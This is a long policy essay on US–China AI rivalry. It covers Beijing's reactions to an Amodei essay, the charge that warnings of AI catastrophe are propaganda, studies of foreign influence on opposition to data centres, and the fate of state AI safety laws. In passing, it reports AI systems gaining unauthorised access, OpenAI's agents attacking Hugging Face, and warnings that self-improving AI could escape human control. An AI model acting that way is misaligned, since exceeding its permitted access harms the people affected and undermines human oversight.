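At a conference in July 2026, Xi said that AI should always remain under human control, according to TVN24. China had used nearly the same words in its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023. Because the phrase is a settled position, it is better evidence of official thinking than a remark prompted by events, but it commits China to very little. The framework is guidance and doesn't limit the pace of development either, since a developer can be vigilant without slowing down.

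The state press acknowledged the risk too. *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen Qingrui, 2026), a Global Times report published two days after the essay, lists Anthropic's four incidents of unauthorised access and OpenAI's finding that Astra had reached its Critical level for hacking. It presents them as real dangers that winning a race would not remove. This is hard to reconcile with Li Yong's packaged story, which the same newspaper printed later that week.

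Officials in Beijing also worry about things that Amodei doesn't. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, accused hostile forces of using AI for propaganda and influence campaigns that threaten China's political system and ideology. A shared fear of losing control of AI could support an agreement with the United States, but Beijing's fear of what foreign AI might tell Chinese citizens could not. Still, the Guardian reported in September that a researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, sees more common ground between the two countries than people suppose, and the framework supports that view.

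How seriously Beijing takes the danger matters for Amodei's argument. The New Indian Express describes a model of a two-player race, built by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. The outcome depends on the gap between the players, the size of the winner's advantage, the harm from losing control, and uncertainty about whether there is a prize. There are four possibilities: both players pause, both race, both want to pause but fear the other will cheat, or the leader pauses while the laggard races, which the researchers call Subversion.

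In his essay, Amodei assumes Subversion and proposes export controls to prevent the sprint. According to The New Indian Express, Subversion ends in the model when the laggard thinks a catastrophe would harm it more, not when it has fewer chips.

A simple calculation, with invented numbers and much cruder than the model, shows how this could be true. Suppose that a laggard that sprints has a 50 percent chance of taking a lead worth 100, and that sprinting adds 10 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe. It should sprint unless a catastrophe would cost it more than 500. Now suppose that chip controls cut its chance of winning to 20 percent:

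| Effect of the controls on the added risk | Added risk | The laggard holds back if a catastrophe costs more than |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 points | 200 |
| Falls in proportion to its chance of winning | 4 points | 500 |

In the first row, the chip controls help deter the sprint. In the second, they don't change the laggard's choice, though they make its sprint less dangerous. Convincing the laggard that a catastrophe would be worse for it helps deter the sprint in both rows, which is a reason to give Beijing much more than one sentence about sharing accident data. Chip controls can still be worth having even if they persuade nobody.

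The signatories of the March 2023 open letter asked all AI labs to pause training of models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, but did not ask for chip controls. One of them was Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who helped draft China's best-known principles for AI ethics. One researcher's signature is weak evidence of his government's view, but it suggests that a proposal without containment provisions can find support in China.

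### What China proposes, and how Americans read it

China's proposals emphasise access as well as safety. In its Global AI Governance Initiative, China says every country has an equal right to develop and use AI, and opposes forming exclusive groups or using technological monopolies to hold others back. Jia Guide, China's ambassador to the UN in Geneva, promoted the initiative in July 2026 at the first session of the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance. He described China as a pioneer in helping other countries build up their AI and share its benefits.

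The most ambitious proposal is a new international body, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Premier Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025 in Shanghai, its likely headquarters, and warned that AI could otherwise end up limited to a few countries and companies. Xi promoted the idea to Asian and Pacific leaders that autumn.

American officials had made their view of such offers clear before Li spoke. In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance warned other countries that AI partnerships with authoritarian regimes meant tying themselves to a master that wanted to infiltrate and seize their information infrastructure. Trend's *Čína sa ohradila voči politizácii technológií a obchodu* reports both his warning and the Chinese foreign ministry's reply that China took AI safety very seriously and opposed drawing ideological lines and stretching the concept of national security. The ministry's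 answer to Amodei 19 months later was similar.

"Winning the Race", the American plan of July 2025, includes a section on countering Chinese influence in international governance bodies, which says Chinese companies have tried to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance. That September, Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected any attempt by international bodies to centralize control of AI. His objection would apply equally to a global regulator in Geneva or Shanghai, so not all American resistance to WAICO comes from suspicion of China.

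Americans who see a bid for influence can find support in Chinese writing on AI. In *China's AI Strategy*, Di recommends using "state subsidies, financial support, diplomatic pressure" to get as many countries as possible to adopt Chinese AI. He borrows Mao's strategy of encircling the cities from the countryside, and proposes winning over developing countries first with open models and low prices. Rebecca Arcesati of MERICS, a German institute that studies China, writes in her introduction to the essay that this competition for third countries has already begun.

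Di is a scholar giving advice, and officials may not take it. The idea that open models make other countries dependent on China also has a weakness, because a government that downloads an open-weight model can keep running it whatever Beijing does. A government renting an American model can lose access overnight, as foreign customers found in June 2026, when the US licence order led Anthropic to switch off Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Countries using Chinese open models could still come to depend on Chinese cloud services, hardware and updates.

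Each government has also supported the other's proposals when they posed little threat to its interests. In the UN General Assembly in 2024, China co-sponsored an American resolution on safe AI, and the United States co-sponsored a Chinese one on helping developing countries build AI capacity. Neither resolution was binding or restricted chips or models.

### Are the two readings alike?

Each government observes that the other's proposal would benefit the country making it, and treats the stated concern as cover for that interest. Both are right about who benefits. A slowdown that keeps everyone in place favors the leader, while a country that is behind gains from rules guaranteeing open access to technology. China would benefit most from a norm against technological monopolies, since the United States has most of the best chips. Each government may still believe in the principle it recommends.

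China has the stronger complaint about harm, because chip controls restrict its access to chips without its consent, while the United States is free to stay out of WAICO. The United States may still lose customers and influence over standards if other countries join. China is also objecting to an existing policy, whereas much of the American worry concerns what a new organisation might become.

China's proposals are no better evidence of sincerity than Amodei's. Anthropic at least offered to admit outside evaluators before anyone else did, though it meant evaluators such as METR, an American organisation, and not Chinese inspectors. China has not offered to limit its own frontier companies or to let foreigners check them. Promoting open and inclusive AI requires little sacrifice from a country whose companies already publish their models. A Chinese offer to let outsiders inspect Z.AI's work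 on self-improving models would be much harder to dismiss as a bid for influence.

### Who speaks for whom

The Global Times editorial called Amodei's proposal a "Cold War playbook". Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* wrongly attributes the phrase to Xi himself. The phrase isn't distinctively Chinese, since The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* had used it about another of Amodei's essays that June.

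The mistake matters, because the voices in Beijing differ in authority and in what they said.

| Voice | Standing | Message in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Xi Jinping | Sets policy | AI must stay under human control |
| Safety governance framework | Official guidance | Self-improving AI may exceed human control |
| Chen Yixin | Minister of state security | Hostile forces use AI against China |
| Foreign ministry | Official statement | Threat narratives and confrontation disrupt governance |
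| China Daily | State-owned paper for foreign readers | The slowdown protects American dominance, but the two countries should talk |
| Global Times | State-run tabloid | The essay is a plan to contain China |
| Experts in Global Times | Their own views, selected by the paper | Mostly that the slowdown serves American interests |

The direct attacks on Amodei's motives came from the newspapers and their experts. Officials were more guarded, although KPBS reports that a top security official accused "certain nations" of using AI to hold others back. Because state media aren't independent, an editorial on a subject this sensitive is unlikely to contradict what officials think. But editorials don't bind the government, and newspapers can be ruder than diplomats, so the framework and the foreign ministry's statements are better guides to what China would accept in a negotiation.

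Chinese commentators made a similar mistake when they treated Amodei's essay as American strategy. He runs a company, and the president rejected his main proposal within days. Of his proposals, only the chip controls were already government policy.

This gave Beijing a practical reason to concentrate on the hostile half of the essay. The September summit had produced a channel for reporting AI incidents. In November, Amodei (2026) welcomed that channel in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* and again called for coordination with China "while also holding the line on export controls". He was still asking Congress for a law to pace the frontier. On 16 November the Commerce Department restricted the renting of advanced chips abroad, much as he had asked in September. A Chinese official who had ignored the proposed slowdown and prepared for tighter controls would have been right to do so.

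## Why are warnings of catastrophe called propaganda in the United States?

On 14 September 2026, the day China's foreign ministry complained of fear-mongering, Trump attacked the same warnings for a different reason. In one post, which RedState's *Trump* (2026) quotes, he described a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres and wrote that "the only one that is happy about it is China". In another, he called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX", according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026). That week, Chinese state newspapers said the call for a slowdown protected American dominance.

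Americans who dismiss warnings of AI catastrophe as propaganda say that the warnings help China, enrich the companies issuing them, or spread the beliefs of a movement, and sometimes they say all three at once. Some evidence supports each accusation. But nearly all the evidence of Chinese involvement concerns opposition to data centres, and that opposition is mostly about electricity bills, water and land. People can oppose a data centre without believing that AI will kill anyone, and Amodei, who warns of catastrophe, runs a company that depends on data centres.

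### Do the warnings help China?

Trump wrote about who is pleased, which is a weaker claim than saying Beijing paid for something. A RedState writer went further, asking whether Beijing was using AI critics to do what he said China did during the pandemic, which was to spread panic and watch Americans fight each other. Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, had just written that AI's own developers sincerely think it "could kill us all" before 2030. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making AI do what people intend, agreed and put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10 percent. The RedState writer offered no evidence that Beijing was using Coxon or Hubinger.

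In June, the Republican senator Cotton (2026) asked the Justice Department to investigate foreign efforts to obstruct American data centres. He accepted that Americans have "valid concerns" about energy costs. But his examples of such foreign efforts included a panel on "the existential threat of AI", which Senator Bernie Sanders hosted in the Capitol on 29 April.

Two of the four panellists came from China. Xue Lan, a professor at Tsinghua University, chairs a national expert committee on AI governance and advises China's cabinet. Zeng Yi heads an AI safety institute in Beijing. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent complained that Sanders was "inviting foreign nationals to tell the United States how to regulate AI", as Domino Theory's *Report Alleges Chinese Influence Behind the AI Data Center Pushback* recounts.

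The critics have a point about Xue, because the audience should know about his government role. But that role also makes him worth hearing for anyone who wants to know what limits China might accept. Zeng is unlikely to be part of a plot to slow only the Americans, because he signed the 2023 letter asking all AI labs, including Chinese ones, to pause.

Beijing's newspapers attacked Amodei's essay, though one would expect them to praise it if Beijing were spreading warnings of catastrophe to slow American AI. This isn't conclusive, since the newspapers may have been objecting to the essay's demand for chip controls, and a government could mock a warning in public while hoping Americans would heed it.

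The accusation is more plausible when it concerns policy, because a slowdown that only Americans observed could well help China. But a warning can be true even if one response to it would benefit a rival.

### Do they help the companies?

In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means shaping rules to suit the companies they are meant to restrain. Sacks was replying to an essay in which Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, described his fears about AI. He blamed the company for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was hurting start-ups.

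Whether safety rules protect large companies depends on how legislators write them. If testing and legal advice cost every developer $5 million a year, a company with billions in revenue would barely notice, while a start-up might close. A rule that applies only to large companies has the opposite effect. California's law on frontier AI, which Anthropic had endorsed the month before Sacks's post, places its main duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so it doesn't fit his charge very well. Self-interest more easily explains Anthropic's support for chip controls, which restrict its Chinese competitors.

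Critics on the left think the companies benefit in another way. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, O'Sullivan argues that talk of extinction makes executives look like humanity's "reluctant guardians", justifies enormous valuations and distracts from present harms, such as the surveillance of warehouse workers. He points to President Biden's executive order on AI, which Trump later revoked. The order mentioned labour and civil rights but placed its strongest obligations on very large models, including future ones.

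Sacks thinks the companies gain from more regulation, while O'Sullivan thinks that warnings help them escape it. Both could be right about different rules. Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy". If the rules would do that, the companies are not asking for them out of self-interest.

Hype is a more plausible motive than regulatory capture, because a company that calls its product dangerously powerful is also telling investors that the product is powerful. But this doesn't explain warnings from people who leave AI companies. NDTV reported that Coxon left Anthropic before his equity had vested. Giving up those shares suggests he was sincere, though he is only one person.

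The warnings are also older than the AI companies, which may profit from the fear of superintelligence but didn't invent it. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modelled a race to catastrophe in 2013, two years before OpenAI existed. O'Sullivan himself traces the idea of machines that improve themselves to the mathematicians John von Neumann and I. J. Good in the 1950s and 1960s.

### Do they spread the beliefs of a movement?

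O'Sullivan credits much of the spread to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good through careful calculation. If future people matter as much as those alive now, even a small chance of extinction can outweigh a great deal of present suffering. He says the movement's donors pay for AI safety research, aligned organisations advise governments, and followers take jobs in AI companies and public bodies. He quotes Jason Matheny, a former head of the American intelligence agencies' research programme, saying that effective altruists can "pick low-hanging fruit within government positions".

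O'Sullivan thinks the concern spread because it had money and access to power, not because experts broadly agreed that it was the most urgent problem. The money and career paths are real, and they weaken one common argument for taking the danger seriously, that so many safety researchers are worried. People who already fear AI are more likely to become safety researchers, which may be part of why Hubinger's colleagues agree with him.

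But a true warning would have much the same history, because the first people to believe it would pay for research and look for jobs where they could do something about it. Not everyone who is worried belongs to the effective altruism movement. China's AI safety framework, which has no obvious connection to it, also warned that AI could escape human control. O'Sullivan sees some merit in studying these risks, and objects mainly to how politicians and companies use the idea.

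### What the studies of foreign influence measured

The most detailed evidence comes from OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026). OpenAI had banned two groups of ChatGPT accounts that were probably run from China.

One group's operators posed as Americans and blamed data centres for rising electricity bills. They probably worked for a private technology company with Chinese provincial governments as clients. They asked ChatGPT for comic strips about a grid operator's auctions of generating capacity, then posted the results on X with hashtags such as #capacityauction. The other group made cartoons attacking American tariffs and technological dominance, with instructions to show Trump and leave out Xi. It was connected to accounts on X that falsely claimed ChatGPT users' data had been compromised.

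Neither campaign attracted much genuine engagement. OpenAI rated the tariff campaign "Category One", meaning it stayed on one platform and showed no sign of spreading. Ben Nimmo, who leads OpenAI's threat investigations, told reporters that the data-centre debate "existed already" and that he saw no sign the operation had succeeded in interfering, according to Michigan Public's *The theory taking the rich by storm* (2026).

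OpenAI has reasons to publicise such campaigns, since it needs data centres and was itself a target. That makes its finding that the campaigns had little effect more credible. But OpenAI could identify these operators because they used ChatGPT. It notes that another Chinese operation favoured Chinese models running on local machines, which an American company would find much harder to observe.

In August the social media company X reported a network of about 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts. About 200 of them, or 0.1 percent, had posted about American AI and energy policy. TechRadar's *X says it found and took down a Chinese bot farm* notes that X did not say how many people saw or responded to the posts.

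State media are easier to study because they publish under their own names. Alethea, which sells services for managing digital risks, counted around 700 mentions of data centres by Chinese, Russian and Iranian state media between January and June (New York Times, cited in Roth, 2026). That is about four a day for all three countries together, and only some were aimed at Americans. The count doesn't measure how many Americans read them or changed their minds.

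The broadest claims come from Sam Lyman's *Foreign Influence in the Campaign against American AI*, a report the Bitcoin Policy Institute published in May 2026. He describes three sources of influence: Chinese and Russian state media, foundations set up by European billionaires, and American nonprofits funded by Neville Roy Singham, an American businessman living in Shanghai. He leaves open whether these sources coordinate, and doesn't measure how many people they reached.

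Lyman argues that Chinese state media warn Americans about data centres while China subsidises up to half of the energy costs of its own. "The asymmetry is what gives the operation away," he writes. The asymmetry does show hypocrisy, but state media that routinely praise China and criticise the United States would produce it without any plan to stop American data centres.

The foreign money traced to groups opposing data centres is also small compared with the total Lyman cites. He writes that foreign-tied charities have put more than $2 billion into American advocacy, and that a "significant portion" now reaches groups driving the campaign against data centres. He also cites the American Energy Institute, which counted more than $39 million from foreign donors to 12 groups opposing data centres. That is about 2 percent of $2 billion, though the two totals may not cover the same donors. Most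 of the donors were Swiss, British or Danish.

One of Lyman's claims about Singham became stronger as it was repeated. Lyman cites an Indian police charge sheet that named the Chinese government as the "ultimate paymaster" of Singham's network. A charge sheet contains police allegations, not court findings. But in his conclusion, Lyman calls the Chinese payments "judicially identified", and Cotton writes that "various investigations have found" the Chinese government to be the paymaster.

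There is better evidence that Singham's groups campaign on the subject. A New York Times investigation found that his network supplied about a quarter of the budget of CodePink, an anti-war group that later campaigned against American data centres. *Anatomy of a Psy-op*, a website published in the Bitcoin Policy Institute's name, lists 21 campaigns in 14 states by the Party for Socialism and Liberation and about $23.6 billion in stalled investment. Neither figure shows how much would have been built without the party's involvement.

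| Study | What it counted | What it showed about reach | Who produced it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, June | Two groups of ChatGPT accounts | Little genuine engagement | An AI company that was also a target |
| X, August | About 200 accounts | No figures published | A network whose owner, Elon Musk, also has an AI company |
| Alethea, July | About 700 state-media mentions | No measured effect on opinion | A company that sells help with such threats |
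| Bitcoin Policy Institute, May | State-media stories, grants and campaigns | Not measured | A think tank that promotes Bitcoin |

OpenAI and X investigated their own platforms. Lyman had been Bessent's chief speechwriter and, before that, policy director at Riot Platforms, a digital asset and AI infrastructure company. His report doesn't name its funders, although it recommends that Congress require advocacy groups to disclose their foreign funding. All four organisations have some reason to find the subject important, though that doesn't make their findings false.

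Almost none of this evidence concerns warnings of catastrophe. The accounts that OpenAI banned posted about bills and tariffs, and the Alethea count covers data centres. Lyman's main link to catastrophe is the Sanders panel, a public event where everyone knew who was speaking.

### Why the effect looks small

In *I'm very skeptical that China has played a meaningful role*, Masley (2026) argues that Americans would have turned against data centres without any foreign help, because the buildings are huge, use as much power as whole cities, and belong to an industry that people associate with billionaires. He says his college classmates in 2011 would have been furious about them. Masley, who describes himself as in favour of markets and economic growth, is not defending a movement he supports.

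He cites two polls by the news site Heatmap. In August 2025, registered voters were evenly split on having a data centre built near them. By May 2026, 71 percent were opposed and 21 percent in favour. Posts that almost nobody engaged with are a poor explanation for a change among tens of millions of voters. Opposition also crosses party lines, with 75 percent of Democrats and 63 percent of Republicans opposing a local data centre in a Gallup poll from March.

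Researchers who track influence campaigns mostly agree that the opposition to data centers is domestic. In *China becomes a scapegoat for US data center backlash*, Samm Sacks, a scholar of US–China technology policy, told Capelouto (2026) that Chinese state media were probably "riding that wave" of American division over AI. Darren Linvill of Clemson University, whose research group follows foreign campaigns online, told NPR, "We haven't found much". He couldn't rule out secret payments to influencers but saw no need for them, because the opponents were real people with real opinions. Sadek, a researcher quoted in *China Didn’t Make People Hate Data Centers*, also found that Americans were leading the online opposition.

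Reporters were able to check at least one specific accusation. Kevin O'Leary, a television personality and investor who was planning an enormous data centre in Utah, said he had found "two cells" working for the Chinese government, one of them the nonprofit Alliance for a Better Utah. An employee said he had claimed that the group was receiving millions of dollars from the Chinese Communist Party. NPR found, in a report carried by Michigan Public, that the group's revenue in 2024 was about $200,000, in line with the previous decade. O'Leary later cut the project to a quarter of its size after the president of the Utah Senate raised concerns.

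The idea of foreign influence still has some basis. OpenAI points to a Chinese campaign in 2022 that used fake accounts against rare-earth companies planning to compete with China. Beijing has an obvious interest in slower American construction. Masley also accepts that fringe groups with Chinese ties, alongside many angry residents, have helped block data centres in one or two places. But evidence that foreign campaigns changed national opinion is lacking.

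Republicans in Congress have nonetheless claimed "strong evidence" that foreign influence is behind some of the opposition, according to E&E News' *Republicans probe China’s influence in data center opposition*. Their letter asking for a briefing cited an estimate that opponents had delayed or blocked $45.8 billion of projects in Virginia alone, as Mint's *Are Chinese bots influencing US citizens?* reports. That estimate measures how successful the opponents were, not whether any of them were working for China.

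### Paid messages about the Chinese threat

Americans with a stake in AI also pay to influence the debate. The journalist Taylor Lorenz wrote in WIRED that Build American AI, a nonprofit linked to executives at OpenAI and the software company Palantir, paid influencers "to spread pro-AI messaging and stoke fears about China". Domino Theory quotes her report, including her view that many viewers probably don't know they are watching political messages from corporate interests.

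The link to OpenAI is through executives, so it doesn't show that the company ordered the campaign. It is still awkward, because Altman wrote in September that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness", while a group linked to people at his company had been paying for messages that add to that pressure.

Other groups have made the argument openly. The head of the American Edge Project, a technology industry lobbying group, wrote that Beijing "cannot out-build us, so it is trying to talk us into handcuffing ourselves", according to Capelouto. In Axios' *China fueling U.S. data center resistance, AI groups claim* (2026), the founder of Innovation Council Action, a pro-AI group run by a former Trump official, blames foreign accounts for driving a "factually dubious" story about AI and asks Congress to act. NPR found that many of the wealthy people promoting the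 theory had money in AI.

The same standard of evidence should apply to these campaigns as to the Chinese ones. Paying for videos doesn't show that they worked. Neither Capelouto nor Domino Theory gives the campaign's budget or audience, and opposition to local data centres in Heatmap's polls was 75 percent in August, slightly higher than in May. Industry money may have done more to get politicians talking about China than to improve voters' opinion of data centres.

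### Why the accusation is hard to answer

People who call a warning propaganda are questioning the speaker's motives, which don't determine whether the warning is true. If a company would warn of catastrophe whether or not the danger was real, its warning tells listeners nothing about the danger, so it gives them no reason to think the danger is smaller than they thought before. Trump's doubts about the people who issue the warnings therefore don't support his conclusion that the danger is a hoax.

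The people accused can't easily prove their motives, because evidence against one accusation can support another. Coxon's willingness to give up shares suggests that he wasn't protecting Anthropic's profits, but a committed member of a movement might do the same. Chinese regulators also worry about losing control of AI, which helps show that the concern isn't confined to effective altruists, but people who already suspect Beijing see it as confirmation.

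Both sides of the debate have financial motives. Trump's 2026 financial disclosures show that he spent millions of dollars on shares in companies including Nvidia, Microsoft and Oracle, according to The New Republic's *Trump Tries to Push AI Conspiracy in Order to Protect His Agenda*. Jensen Huang, who agreed with Trump during a podcast that there was too much alarm about AI, was then running Nvidia, which sells most of the chips. Disqualifying speakers for having a financial interest would exclude almost everyone prominent in this debate.

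Roth worries that critics of AI will censor themselves to avoid being called foreign agents, a charge that campaigners against nuclear weapons also faced during the Cold War. He argues that officials and companies could stretch findings about data centres to discredit criticism of AI in general. Cotton's letter already comes close to this by listing a discussion of extinction among efforts to stop construction.

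People can check some warnings without knowing the motives behind them. For example, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and outside investigators examined what happened. But Hubinger's estimate that AI has more than a 10 percent chance of killing everyone within a decade depends on judgements about systems that don't exist yet, and no experiment today could confirm or refute it. People who can't assess the reasoning have to decide whether to trust Hubinger, which is why accusations about motive are so effective against this kind of warning.

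## Has the race argument stopped AI regulation?

Politicians who take the danger of AI catastrophe seriously can still use the race argument to oppose regulation, because an American rule might only mean that China builds the dangerous systems first. Politicians who think the danger is a hoax don't need the race argument to oppose regulation.

In the United States, the race argument has worked much better against limits on the speed of AI development than against other rules. States have passed AI safety laws despite it, and Congress has so far declined to override them. But the best-known of these laws mainly require companies to publish safety plans and report accidents. Fear of China may have helped keep them that mild, although cost and ordinary lobbying could also explain it.

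### Is safety worth sacrificing for speed?

Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, gives the name "Regulation Sacrifice" to the belief that an extra month of speed does more for national security than any reduction in risk from oversight. A government that believes this will try to win first and regulate later. Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, doesn't dispute that there is a race. He asks whether deregulation would make the country that tried it safer, and answers that it would do so only if three assumptions held:

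- A lead gained through deregulation would last.
- Rules slow developers down enough to matter.
- Being first brings more security than rapid, lightly governed development takes away.

Abiri rejects all three. He disputes the first with data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two models' answers. The top American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3 percent in January 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025. But Epoch AI's estimate of an average lag of seven months covers the same period, so American companies kept their lead, and they did it by releasing better models. Someone who expects the last few months before AGI to decide everything would still value that lead.

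Abiri disputes the second assumption, arguing that clear rules reduce uncertainty and that environmental standards helped to create the electric-car makers Tesla and BYD. But car makers had years to adapt, while the race argument is about months. Whether the assumption holds also depends on the rule. It is right about a six-month moratorium that only Americans observed, which would use up most of a lead of six to eight months. But it is wrong about a reporting law that took up 2 percent of a company's working time, or about a week a year.

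He argues against the third assumption much as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue against racing, but he puts more emphasis on criminals and terrorists, who could also get hold of dangerous capabilities if nobody oversaw those capabilities.

### The evidence from each country

Abiri's American evidence is mostly people making the race argument openly. Senator Ted Cruz said in 2025 that the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation, not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". When President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI, he called its requirements "onerous" and a threat to American leadership. In March 2025 OpenAI told the government that state AI laws could undermine national security, and Google asked for a federal law to override state laws on frontier models. Amodei had made the argument earlier, telling the Senate in July 2023 that pausing American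 development would only "hand over its power" to adversaries.

The Chinese evidence is thinner, as Abiri acknowledges, because Beijing makes policy in private. His best example is the generative AI rules China issued in July 2023. An earlier draft would have required companies to get a licence before launching any such service. The final version dropped this, along with an accuracy requirement that companies could hardly have met, but kept security assessments, registration of algorithms and strict limits on content.

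A government that wanted economic growth might have softened the draft the same way, so the softening is weak evidence that Beijing was reacting to the United States. China also deregulated less than the phrase "mutually assured deregulation" suggests, since its regulators delayed model releases by months that year.

Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* gives another direct example of American talk affecting the Chinese debate. Technology policy scholar Samm Sacks was at a conference in Shanghai when the Trump administration published its AI plan in July 2025. The plan opens with the claim that the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI. A Chinese participant said this made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. This is only one remark, but it describes the mechanism Abiri has in mind.

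### How companies brought the argument to Washington

Transformer, a publication about AI policy, traces the American argument back to 2017, when China published its national AI plan. Its account has a point of view, and it discloses that its main funder, formerly called Open Philanthropy, also paid for think-tank work that shaped the Biden administration's thinking about China and AI. The individual episodes are specific, though:

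| When | Who | How they invoked China | What they wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Sam Altman, OpenAI | Told US intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" | Billions in government funding |
| 2018 | Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook | Told the Senate that restrictions would let Chinese competitors get ahead | Fewer new rules after a privacy scandal |
| 2024 | Andreessen Horowitz | Paid for a website saying a California safety bill would "let China take the lead on AI" | The bill's defeat |
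| January 2025 | Alexandr Wang, Scale AI | Ran a full-page newspaper advertisement headed "America Must Win the AI War" | A five-point plan for winning |
| March 2025 | OpenAI | Mentioned China more than 30 times in its advice on the federal AI plan | Faster data-centre construction, government customers and looser copyright rules |
| August 2025 | Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz | Launched a political fund against policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority" | Sympathetic candidates; the fund raised over $100 million |

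One of the officials who dealt with Altman's claim later concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch".

The defence companies Palantir and Scale AI also urged the Pentagon to spend more on AI to counter China. The Pentagon's budget request for AI rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. In the same period, Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion, and Scale AI won one worth $249 million. The Pentagon had its own reasons to want AI, so the timing doesn't show that lobbying caused the increase.

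Some people who favoured the race argument later joined the government. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, had been a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, and Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, had been a managing director at Scale AI.

Companies have also used the race to argue for opposite policies. Anthropic says the United States should win by denying China advanced chips, while Nvidia says America wins by selling its technology to the world. Sacks told Transformer that in Washington you can "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". Still, there is much clearer evidence that companies used the argument than that it changed how anyone voted.

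### Congress and the state laws

The race argument had its most direct test in 2025, when House Republicans put a ten-year ban on state AI regulation into a budget bill. According to Abiri, supporters warned that without the ban the United States would lose the race to China. Republicans controlled Congress, but on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) recounts. The margin exaggerates the opposition, since even Cruz, who had championed the ban, voted to remove it once it was clearly going to fail.

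Republicans tried again that November, as Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*. In December, Trump signed an executive order creating a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also barred states with "onerous" AI laws from receiving some federal broadband money.

In June 2026, two House members, one from each party, published a draft bill that would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In exchange, frontier developers would have faced audits twice a year (Tech Times, *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years*, 2026). A group of 203 state lawmakers from 42 states opposed the freeze.

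In July, the same two members, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, which applies only to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It would have stopped states from adding their own rules on risk disclosure, audits and incident reports. In November, after the Democrats had won both houses of Congress, Trahan announced changes that would let stricter state laws stand. By the end of that month, no federal attempt to override state AI laws had become a statute, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

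Federal pressure has had more effect on individual states. In February 2026 the White House told the leader of the Utah Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to HB 286, an AI safety bill by Republican Doug Fiefia. The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate, as Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports. Fiefia then beat a sitting senator in a primary with 69.5 percent of the vote, and plans to bring the bill back.

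Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law with a weaker one in May, while the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI were suing over the original. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, says the new version removes many safety and testing requirements. Connecticut's governor, by contrast, signed a broad AI law, SB 5, although a technology trade group had asked him to veto it.

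### What the laws require

Counting laws can be misleading here, because the race argument is about laws that can delay a model. The same trade group found that states enacted 131 of the 1,134 AI bills introduced in 2025, but that count includes AI bills of every kind.

| Rule | What it requires | Can it delay a model? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 (2024) | Safety tests before release | Yes | Vetoed |
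| California's frontier AI law (2025) | Published safety plans and incident reports | Very little | Passed |
| New York's RAISE Act | Published safety plans and incident reports | Very little | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| Utah HB 286 (2026) | Safety plans, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers | Very little | Died after White House opposition |
| EU AI Act, on the most powerful general-purpose models | Testing and reduction of serious risks | Yes, since the European Commission can have a model withdrawn | Passed |
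| China's generative AI rules (2023) | Security assessments and content rules | Yes, before public release | In force |

Among the American bills in the table, the one that could have delayed a model failed, and two of the three built around disclosure passed. One would expect this pattern if the race argument mainly protected speed, but also if companies simply fought hardest against the most expensive rules.

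California's veto is weak evidence that fear of China stops AI regulation. Governor Gavin Newsom objected mainly that SB 1047 singled out the largest models without considering how people used them, and he signed the disclosure law a year later. The race argument also poorly explains the White House's opposition to Utah's bill, which would hardly have slowed anyone. The public parts of the White House letter call the bill "unfixable" and don't mention China.

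Opponents of state laws often don't mention China. At a debate in December 2026, the head of the trade group argued that inconsistent state rules would be costly for small businesses (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). His group estimates that overriding state laws would benefit the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035, based on its own assumptions about how quickly people would adopt AI.

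China already requires checks before release, as the last row of the table shows, which counts against the claim that it would never accept such rules. However, those checks apply to services for the public and are largely about political content. They don't stop a Chinese company from training a more powerful model and using it internally.

### Does mentioning China change what people want?

In a Gallup poll, 80 percent of Americans wanted the government to keep rules on AI safety and data security even if that meant developing AI more slowly. Only 9 percent preferred faster development with fewer rules. Support for keeping the rules was almost as high among Republicans, at 79 percent.

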